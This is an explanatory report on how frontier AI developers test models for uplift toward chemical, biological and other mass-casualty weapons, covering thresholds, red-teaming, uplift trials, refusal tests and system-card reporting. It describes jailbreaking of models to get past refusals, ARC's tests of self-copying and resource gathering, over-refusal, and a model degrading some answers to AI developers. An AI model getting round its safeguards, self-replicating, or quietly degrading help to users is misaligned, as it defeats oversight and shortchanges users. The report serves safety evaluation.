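# How frontier language models are tested for help with mass-casualty violence, and how the results are reported

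## What the tests are meant to find out

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions, writes software and carries out longer tasks. Its knowledge of chemistry, microbiology and engineering is useful to students and scientists, but some of it could also help a person who wants to kill. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, therefore test major new ones before release to see whether they would help someone cause mass casualties. The companies publish the results, sometimes with details removed. Two of them, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of Claude), have published long accounts of their rules and their models' scores.

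Developers set different thresholds for mass casualties. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers thousands of deaths, or damage worth billions of dollars, as one possible definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no general number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, such as a threat to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It makes sense to define "mass-casualty harm" broadly, as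 any attack that kills or gravely injures dozens of people or more, because developers test across that whole range, though not all of it in the same way.

### Two branches of harm

Developers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in their safety frameworks. These public policies set levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and the stronger safeguards each one requires. Attacks with guns, vehicles or explosives have no capability threshold. Developers address these attacks mostly through usage policies, the rules every customer accepts, and through tests of whether the model refuses requests that break those rules.

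The bans cover both branches. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit terrorism and violence, and "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists improvised explosive devices in the same line as biological and nuclear weapons and has a separate section on violent extremism.

OpenAI's criteria help explain why only some weapons get thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to severe harm, evaluators must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must reach the severe level. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does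 not apply these criteria to guns, but mass shootings would probably not meet them, because they kill far fewer than thousands of people and attackers have long carried them out without AI. This reasoning is less able to explain what OpenAI leaves out under the lower legal line, since a bomb in a crowded building could kill more than 50 people. The four risk categories that OpenAI sets out under that definition are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with none for conventional attacks.

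### Why biology gets most of the attention

Most CBRN testing covers biology. One reason is that an agent that spreads from person to person could, by OpenAI's estimate, kill millions of people, and societies would have few ways to stop it. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category, but it gives priority to biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and it uses their results to judge the whole category. A published verdict on "biological and chemical" ability may therefore be based on very little chemistry testing.

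Nuclear weapons could be worse still, but they are hard to study in the open. The expertise needed to build one is classified, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment that no chatbot can supply. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting, so it lists nuclear and radiological risks as a research topic and sets no threshold for them. In biology, know-how is a larger part of the obstacle. OpenAI hypothesises in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a main bottleneck for beginners is practical laboratory skill, including the tacit knowledge that experienced workers rarely write down. A model that explains and troubleshoots might supply some of that.

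Biology is also dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve good or bad ends. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* notes that abilities which help scientists understand disease and develop therapies are also relevant to biological security. A developer can't remove them without losing much of the model's usefulness in medicine.

Developers organise their tests around threat models. A threat model is a stated account of who might cause the harm, by what route, and at which steps a model could help. Two are common:

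- **A novice pursuing a known agent.** The model helps someone with limited training make a weapon that already exists. OpenAI calls the matching threshold High and Anthropic calls it CB-1.
- **An expert pursuing a new agent.** The model helps skilled people create something more dangerous than existing defences anticipate. OpenAI's name for this threshold is Critical, and Anthropic's is CB-2.

OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The companies differ more over the expert. OpenAI asks whether the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or whether the model, connected to equipment, could complete the whole production cycle with no human involved. Anthropic imagines a team that has recent PhDs and millions of dollars, and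 asks whether the model could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. It is considering damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model could therefore, in principle, cross one company's upper threshold but not the other's.

### Uplift

The tests are meant to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. A model that only repeats information available in a library has not made its user more dangerous. Measuring uplift therefore requires a baseline showing how well people do without the model.

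Take an invented example. Of the people who attempt some task without the model, 10% succeed. Of those who have the model, 25% succeed. There are two ways to express the uplift:

- as a difference, 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points;
- as a ratio, 25% ÷ 10% = 2.5 times.

The difference and the ratio between success rates with and without the model are both correct ways to report its effect. The difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred people who try, and the ratio gives the factor by which the model multiplies the existing success rate. A ratio on its own can mislead when success is rare, since a rise from 1% to 2.5% multiplies the rate by 2.5 but adds only one and a half successes per hundred people. The two original percentages are the most useful figures for a reader.

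The choice of baseline matters just as much. For its novice threshold, OpenAI measures a model's uplift against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For new weapons, Anthropic uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as each generation of models becomes normal. However, a new model can show large uplift over 2021 while adding almost nothing to what last year's models already offer. The risk a release adds beyond that from models and tools already available is called its marginal risk. OpenAI takes this into account by allowing itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor.

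None of this settles how much uplift is too much. The High threshold refers to "meaningful" assistance to novices, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of them or 100%. The objection is fair, because the wording doesn't establish whether a result like 10% against 25% meets the threshold. OpenAI leaves that decision to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

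### Ability, refusal and safeguards

A newspaper report that a chatbot "can help build a weapon" could mean that the model has the necessary knowledge, that it provides that knowledge when asked, or that a determined person managed to get it out of the finished product. These are separate findings, and testers need a different version of the model for each.

Some tests measure whether the model is able to help. This is best measured on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that some evaluators call "railfree", because a model that declines a question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a capable attacker could extract. If the tested version still refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that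 counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper bound.

**Will it help when asked?** Testers use the model as trained for release but without surrounding filters. Refusal behaviour trained into the model is called a model-level safeguard. OpenAI runs its main refusal tests in this form so that filters don't hide unsafe responses from the model. The better tests measure more than refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a move towards safe completions, which are responses that contain nothing the developer's policy disallows, whether or not they are outright refusals. For example, a model might answer a question about a disease in general terms and leave out the dangerous specifics. The opposite failure is over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Any model could score perfectly on harmful requests by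 refusing everything, so that score should be reported with the over-refusal rate, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

**Can a determined user get help from the deployed product?** Answering this requires testing the full product, including the separate filters, monitors and account checks around the model, which are called system-level safeguards. Some safeguards act immediately, such as a filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that switches the system to a less capable model when it detects a risky biology query. Filters can also flag harmless queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these switches by about 85%, mainly to avoid affecting people with ordinary health and study questions. Other safeguards apply to the user's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects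 someone trying to use its tools to plan violence.

A helpful-only model may show an alarming ability that the public cannot access, and a model with a high refusal score may still have dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with stricter and looser safeguards, identifies the configuration behind each set of results. Readers should check that label before comparing any two scores.

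### What counts as evidence

Five kinds of evidence recur:

- Question sets are written exams, often on laboratory problems, that testers score against the results of human experts.
- Red-teaming means having people or programs deliberately try to draw harmful help from a model before or after release, and in expert red-teaming specialists judge whether what they obtained would matter in practice.
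- An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not on the same task.
- A refusal evaluation is a set of requests used to measure how often a model declines or answers safely.
- Tests of the deployed safeguards are attacks on the full product, filters included, to see what gets through.

Only an uplift trial measures uplift directly, but trials are slow and need many participants. Question sets are easy enough to run on every release, so OpenAI relies on automated tests first and adds expert red-teaming or laboratory studies when it wants firmer evidence. It sets an indicative threshold for each automated test in advance, and treats reaching that score as a sign, but not proof, that the model is near a capability threshold.

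Test scores are weak evidence of what a model can do, whether they are high or low. Passing an exam about laboratory work is not the same as doing the work, and OpenAI accepts that a high score on such a test does not establish that a model has crossed the threshold. A low score may be misleading because better prompting or tools might have raised it, and OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Given this uncertainty, developers have sometimes treated a model as if it had crossed the threshold. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

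OpenAI builds its main refusal test sets from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so a 10% failure rate on them would not mean that one in ten real requests gets a harmful answer. An average score also understates the chance that a persistent user will eventually get harmful help. If attempts were independent, a model that refused 99 times out of 100 would still have about a 63% chance of giving harmful help at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI therefore also runs a test with automated attackers that adapt as they go, and the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it withholds harmful help in every one. This test leaves out the production filters, so it measures only one of the product's layers of protection.

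### System cards and their readers

Developers publish most of these results in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or a technical report. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results and its reasons for releasing the model. Laws in California and the European Union now affect part of what developers disclose.

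The cards can be very long. Anthropic's September 2026 card is more than 200 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Outside researchers, policy specialists and independent commentators still read them closely. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a statement on page 13 of its card about degrading some answers to AI developers drew an immediate outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The critics included the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy.

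Readers also complain about what the reports leave out. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and thought it revealed relatively little about what was going on. Some omissions are deliberate. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results for safety or to protect intellectual property. It also keeps some biology questions unpublished so that later models cannot learn the answers in training, which means outsiders cannot inspect the questions behind the score.

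## GPT-4 and its expert red team, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since released several generations of stronger models. The 2023 findings are therefore little help in judging what a current model can do, but the testing methods have lasted longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a long safety document, the *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes how outside experts probed the model for dangerous abilities. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet published capability thresholds, so the experts had no agreed level of ability to measure the model against.

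### The testers and their access

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to test it the same month. The company engaged more than 50 people from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI thanked 41 of them by name and noted that taking part did not mean they endorsed its release plans.

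Madhumita Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of these testers for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the Financial Times. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour. If that range holds for 50 people, testing took 500 to 2,000 hours in total. The testers divided this time among 12 areas of risk, including weapons, privacy and economic disruption.

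The experts tested several versions of the model. One, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, followed instructions but had minimal safety training. Others had safeguards still in development and were earlier versions of GPT-4-launch, the model released to the public. Paul Röttger, a tester who studied online hate speech, told Sifted that he would try harmful requests, report the bad answers, and try again after OpenAI had worked on them.

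Unlike a true helpful-only model, GPT-4-early still refused some innocent requests and hedged too much, so the testers may have seen less than it could do. At least one group, the Alignment Research Center, never had the final version. The center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and OpenAI acknowledged that the released model had improved in ways relevant to those abilities.

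### What OpenAI concluded about weapons

The testers examined nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was "an insufficient condition for proliferation", since an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to obtain. But the model could change what an attacker knew. The testers researched a set of questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and they finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI therefore considered the main danger to be the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to non-experts. It expected people without formal scientific training to benefit most.

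The comparison with search engines is the closest the exercise came to measuring uplift, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions, the number of people who tried them or the average time saved. The testers also chose the questions themselves. OpenAI had picked them for their expertise, so it inferred its conclusion about untrained users from how specialists performed.

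The testers also found that GPT-4's answers were often vague or impractical, or contained errors that could delay an attacker. Longer answers had more errors, and wrong answers often looked persuasive. OpenAI reported that the testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. But Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the team, told Murgia that GPT-4 with outside tools attached had suggested a new compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. Murgia does not report that anyone checked whether it would work. OpenAI may have been describing the model without tools, in which case its finding is little evidence of what the model could do with them.

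OpenAI did not ask the team to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for such a purpose. The weapons chapter covered conventional weapons only in a footnote, and guns and attack planning appeared mainly in the card's examples of harmful content.

### The same request, before and after

In each of those examples, OpenAI printed a request with the answers from GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch side by side. The main set has seven pairs of answers. Three of the requests concern mass killing, making a dangerous chemical at home, and buying unlicensed guns. The other four concern self-harm, threats, antisemitism and money laundering. GPT-4-early produced harmful content in response to all seven. GPT-4-launch refused six, but still wrote a hostile sentence in response to the request for antisemitic text. The main body of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* has a similar pair about bombs, and another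 in which the early model refused an ordinary question about cheap cigarettes and the later one answered it.

Two kinds of training produced most of the change. In the first, people ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to favour the higher-ranked ones. In the second, GPT-4 itself graded each response against a written rubric, sorting it into a class such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It also used its models to rewrite harmful requests as similar but harmless ones, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell them apart.

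A pair of answers shows that the two versions behaved differently on one request, which fits OpenAI's claim that training changed the model. It doesn't show how often either version behaves that way. OpenAI called its examples "cherry picked" and cautioned that answers vary from one attempt to the next. If an early model gave a harmful answer to some request 20% of the time and a later model did so 10% of the time, about 18% of randomly drawn pairs (0.2 × 0.9) would have a harmful answer followed by a safe one. Anyone looking for such a pair would soon find one, and in print it would look the same as a pair from a model that had gone from always complying to always refusing.

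GPT-4's refusals of the testers' prompts may not carry over to other wordings. OpenAI used those prompts in training and collected extra data to improve refusals about dangerous chemicals, so a refusal on that subject may reflect practice on very similar requests. OpenAI acknowledged that determined users could still get harmful answers from the launch version. Readers also cannot tell how much the early version's answers would have helped anyone, because OpenAI redacted the dangerous parts. That was the right decision, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the instructions were correct.

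OpenAI used separate automated tests to measure how often its models produced disallowed content. It gave each model prompts designed to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm, illicit advice and similar content, then used software classifiers and human reviewers to judge the responses. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On sensitive subjects such as medical advice, it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often.

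The 82% is a ratio, so readers need the underlying rates to interpret it, but they can only estimate those from OpenAI's bar chart. OpenAI did print both rates for a public test of toxic language, in which 6.48% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 0.73% of GPT-4's were toxic. The 82% also covers many kinds of disallowed content together, so it can't be read as a result about weapons. Because it compares two different models, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the safety work on GPT-4.

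### Anthropic's biology exercise

Four months after the GPT-4 release, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described a narrower and deeper test. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts. This was much less time than the estimate for GPT-4, but all of it went to biology. The experts used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, and they learned to get past the model's refusals.

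Anthropic and the experts began with threat models. They worked out which information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate the model's answers would need to be and how often it would need to get them right. This is a better starting point than a single alarming answer, because causing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information in sequence.

Anthropic found that the models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied but more common in some, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with internet access alone, and could enable them to do some things they otherwise could not. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and warned that the risk could become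 real within two to three years. It also reported that training changes and filters reduced harmful outputs.

Anthropic withheld the evidence for nearly all of this. It did not name the areas where the model did well or publish scores from the quantitative tests it had built with the experts. It had good reason, since a list of a model's most dangerous subjects would help people who want to do harm, but outsiders could not verify the finding.

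The forecast has been fairly accurate about what models can do. By September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. However, Anthropic also made the forecast, and its judgment about the model's ability is not evidence that anyone has used the model to do harm.

### How far expert judgment can go

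Red-teaming is most useful when nobody yet knows what to test for. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give the example of GPT-4o, a later model that could hold spoken conversations. Testers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and a repeatable test for the problem. A fixed set of questions would probably have missed it, because someone has to think of a failure before they can write a question about it.

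Experts are less good at measuring uplift. Neither the GPT-4 exercise nor Anthropic's had a control group working without the model. Anthropic recognised this gap and called a comparison with a search engine a very important experiment to run repeatedly. Without such a comparison, experts have to estimate how much someone with less knowledge would gain, which is difficult. After Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, several experts reported that the model was most helpful in areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that this might partly reflect how hard it is to notice errors outside one's own field.

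The results also depend on who is invited to test the model. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that its recruitment favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi and told Murgia that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, which a team working only in English would not have found.

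Expert red teaming provides its weakest evidence when it finds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low, and that results can change with the team's instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. If 100 random, independent attempts produce no harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20. Expert attempts are neither random nor independent, so they don't support even that upper limit.

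Several GPT-4 testers were uneasy about ending the testing at release. Many of those who spoke to Murgia thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job. But Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 could assist crimes, argued that systems behave differently once people use them. Aviv Ovadya, another tester, told Marketplace that this kind of testing needed to go further.

### What later cards kept and replaced

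OpenAI continued to use outside experts for later models, and recruited more of them. For GPT-4o it worked with more than 100 testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages in total, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*. It also kept turning testers' findings into structured tests. For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (requests built to get around a model's refusals) that earlier testing had uncovered, and added new rounds of automated attacks.

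Comparisons over many requests have largely replaced paired answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, and considers unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe answers. OpenAI has since repeated such refusal tests across releases.

OpenAI also no longer gives a loose verdict on weapons. It now judges a model against a defined threshold and can act before the evidence is conclusive, as it did with GPT-5 and, according to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, with ChatGPT agent.

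Anthropic began to run controlled trials alongside its expert reviews, which helps when the experts disagree. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, for example, described the experts' conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "mixed". For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts rate uplift on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few specialists could provide. Anthropic said that a median of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign of ability at its novice threshold. For its upper threshold, a notable result required a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The median was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

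A scale makes opinions easier to compare across models, but they are still opinions, often from very few people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the later model probably falls short of the upper threshold. It objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on subjective ratings, that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of them, and that the ratings for chemical weapons came from only three experts.

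## Claude Opus 4 and a threshold that could not be ruled out

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves a person's work, which expert reviewers can only estimate. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and give everyone the same task and amount of time. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores. Researchers can't ask participants to make a real weapon, so participants in early trials wrote answers or plans.

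### The trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial for RAND, an American research organisation. The trial used two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack, in four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours. Four biologists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 to 9.

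Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The graders found none of the plans satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues ran three extra teams, for a total of 15, and the results from these three suggest that the people mattered more than the model. Two of the teams knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last even though both had a model. The third was skilled at jailbreaks and got the highest score of all, which Mouton and colleagues attributed mainly to careful reading of academic papers. The graders also didn't formally discuss this team's plan, and those discussions lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

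One of the two models refused so many questions that most of the teams using it went back to search engines. RAND was therefore testing products with their safeguards in place, so its result is weak evidence about what the underlying models could do.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, also published in January 2024, describes a larger trial. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five research tasks, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse, while the non-experts used the standard one. The graders did not know who had used the model.

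GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction sets a stricter standard for each comparison, because many comparisons will produce some large differences by chance. OpenAI said in a footnote that the accuracy gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

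OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that both conclusions may overstate the results. One statistical reason to agree is that small trials often miss real effects, so "no significant difference" means only that a trial did not detect one. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger could do far more harm.

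### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had tested both in an uplift trial, which was unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists only Anthropic as having run one, though it leaves out OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

Anthropic hired participants through two outside firms and formed groups of 8 to 10 people. Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude without its safeguards, along with its extended reasoning mode and research tools, but received no hints about how to use them. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. In its description of the trial,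 Anthropic did not report whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether the graders knew who had used Claude.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

These percentages are scores on a rubric, so 63% is not the share of participants who wrote a workable plan. Anthropic reported that all participants made critical errors, but those with Claude made substantially fewer.

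Anthropic had set two cut-offs based on its own analysis of the threat. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the 2.8 cut-off to rule out the danger.

The small size of the groups supports that caution. Suppose, in an invented trial, that nine people without a model score 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 35, 45 and 60, an average of 25. Nine people with the model score 35, 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 80 and 85, an average of 60. The ratio is 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4, which is below 2.8. If the best person in the control group had been ill and a replacement had scored 15 instead of 60, the control average would fall to 20 and the ratio would rise to 3.0, which is above 2.8. With the original scores, a standard approximation gives a 95% range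 for the ratio of about 1.4 to 4.

Anthropic did not explain what its "±" figures mean, but the result is uncertain under either of the two most likely readings. If they describe the spread among individual participants, the same calculation for groups of nine gives Opus 4 a range of roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins on each average, the range is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8. Under the second reading, even Sonnet 4's range reaches about 3, so the trial alone probably could not clear the smaller model.

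### The other biology tests

Besides the trial, Anthropic's biology section included five other kinds of test for the novice threshold and a public benchmark of general laboratory knowledge.

| Test | Purpose | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | To learn how much sensitive help biosecurity specialists could get from the model | Substantially more risk in some areas, but critical errors remained |
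| Long-form virology tasks | To see whether the model could complete long technical tasks with tools | 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other |
| Virology Capabilities Test | To test practical virology questions that include images | Above the average for human experts |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | To compare the model's knowledge with that of specialists | Better than experts on 17 of 33 questions |
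| DNA synthesis screening evasion | To check whether the model could defeat the screening that DNA suppliers use | Passed parts of the test but never the whole |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | To measure general skills in biological research | At or above human level on three parts |

The virology tasks gave the strongest reason for concern. Anthropic had decided to treat a score below 50% as evidence that a model was under the threshold, and a score above 80% as evidence that it was over. Opus 4 scored 83%, although Anthropic took the best of five attempts. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on the same tasks.

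Other results were less worrying or harder to interpret. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the bioweapons knowledge questions than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fell well short of the 27 correct answers Anthropic had set as its level of concern. Anthropic considered that test unreliable because human grading varied. Opus 4 passed the human average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but this added little information because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already done so.

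Anthropic used three more tests for a higher threshold, which at the time concerned help to state weapons programmes. They were questions about engineering harmless organisms, short computational biology tasks, and two days of conversations with a bioengineering expert. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far below this threshold.

Almost all the published evidence was about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results.

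### The argument for stronger safeguards

The threshold in question was Anthropic's novice threshold, which it then called CBRN-3. A model that reached it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic also required those protections for a model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Its case for Opus 4 can be set out in four steps:

1. A model should have ASL-3 protections unless the evidence shows that it is far enough below the threshold.
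2. Low scores on the uplift trial and the other tests would be evidence of that kind.
3. Opus 4's scores were not clearly low enough.
4. Opus 4 should therefore have ASL-3 protections.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not mean that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

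In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The protections are the same in practice, but in the second case Anthropic does not claim to know that the model has reached ASL-3, and new evidence could lead it to lift the protections.

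Anthropic's rule requires safeguards when a trial is inconclusive, which reverses the usual treatment of such results. Researchers who look for a significant difference in a small, noisy study will tend to find none, and readers may take that as reassurance. Under Anthropic's rule, the same noise counts against the model. This gives the developer a reason to run larger and better trials, since only convincing evidence can lift the requirement.

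The rule is easier to accept when the safeguards impose a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. The safeguards for Opus 4 included filters that monitored questions and answers, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests and would add moderate computing costs. These drawbacks seem reasonable in exchange for protection against a small chance of a pandemic. If the only safeguard had been to withhold the model from everyone, the rule would have needed a much stronger defence.

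Anthropic chose the cut-offs of 2.8 and 5 and did not explain how it arrived at them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the upper cut-off in this trial. Anthropic also gave an alternative figure, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Under Ho and Berg's best guess at the formula, this is equivalent to a ratio of 5.

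This is a real flaw, but it did not affect the decision about Opus 4, which depended on the lower cut-off. A model could reach 2.8 with an average score of 70%, only seven points above Opus 4's. Anthropic defends the lower figure by saying that written trials are weaker evidence than realistic ones, and that it had adopted a similar cut-off anyway to be conservative.

Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, though it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accept that publishing a rubric might help an attacker, but they doubt that publishing the range of possible scores would. They're right, because an attacker who knows the maximum score still can't learn from it how to reach that score.

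A larger problem is that Anthropic set a numerical threshold and then overrode it. It considered 2.53 "sufficiently close" to require protections and 1.70 low enough to do without them, but gave no rule for the values in between. A company could use the same discretion to excuse a model that scored slightly above a threshold. Self-serving judgment is less of a worry in this case because Anthropic chose the more burdensome conclusion.

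**Does a plan on paper predict an attack?** Ho and Berg describe two objections from sceptics. Making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill that people learn only by doing, and it takes laboratories and equipment that are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Anthropic's trial tested neither of these directly. The objections weaken the evidence from a high score more than from a low one, because someone who writes a good plan may still fail in the laboratory, while someone who cannot write a coherent plan with a model's help is unlikely to carry one out. Written trials are therefore more useful for showing that a model falls below a danger threshold than for showing that it has crossed one, and Anthropic was using this trial to try to show that Opus 4 fell below the threshold. Even a low score could miss a risk, because a model might be little help with planning and still be useful when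 an experiment goes wrong.

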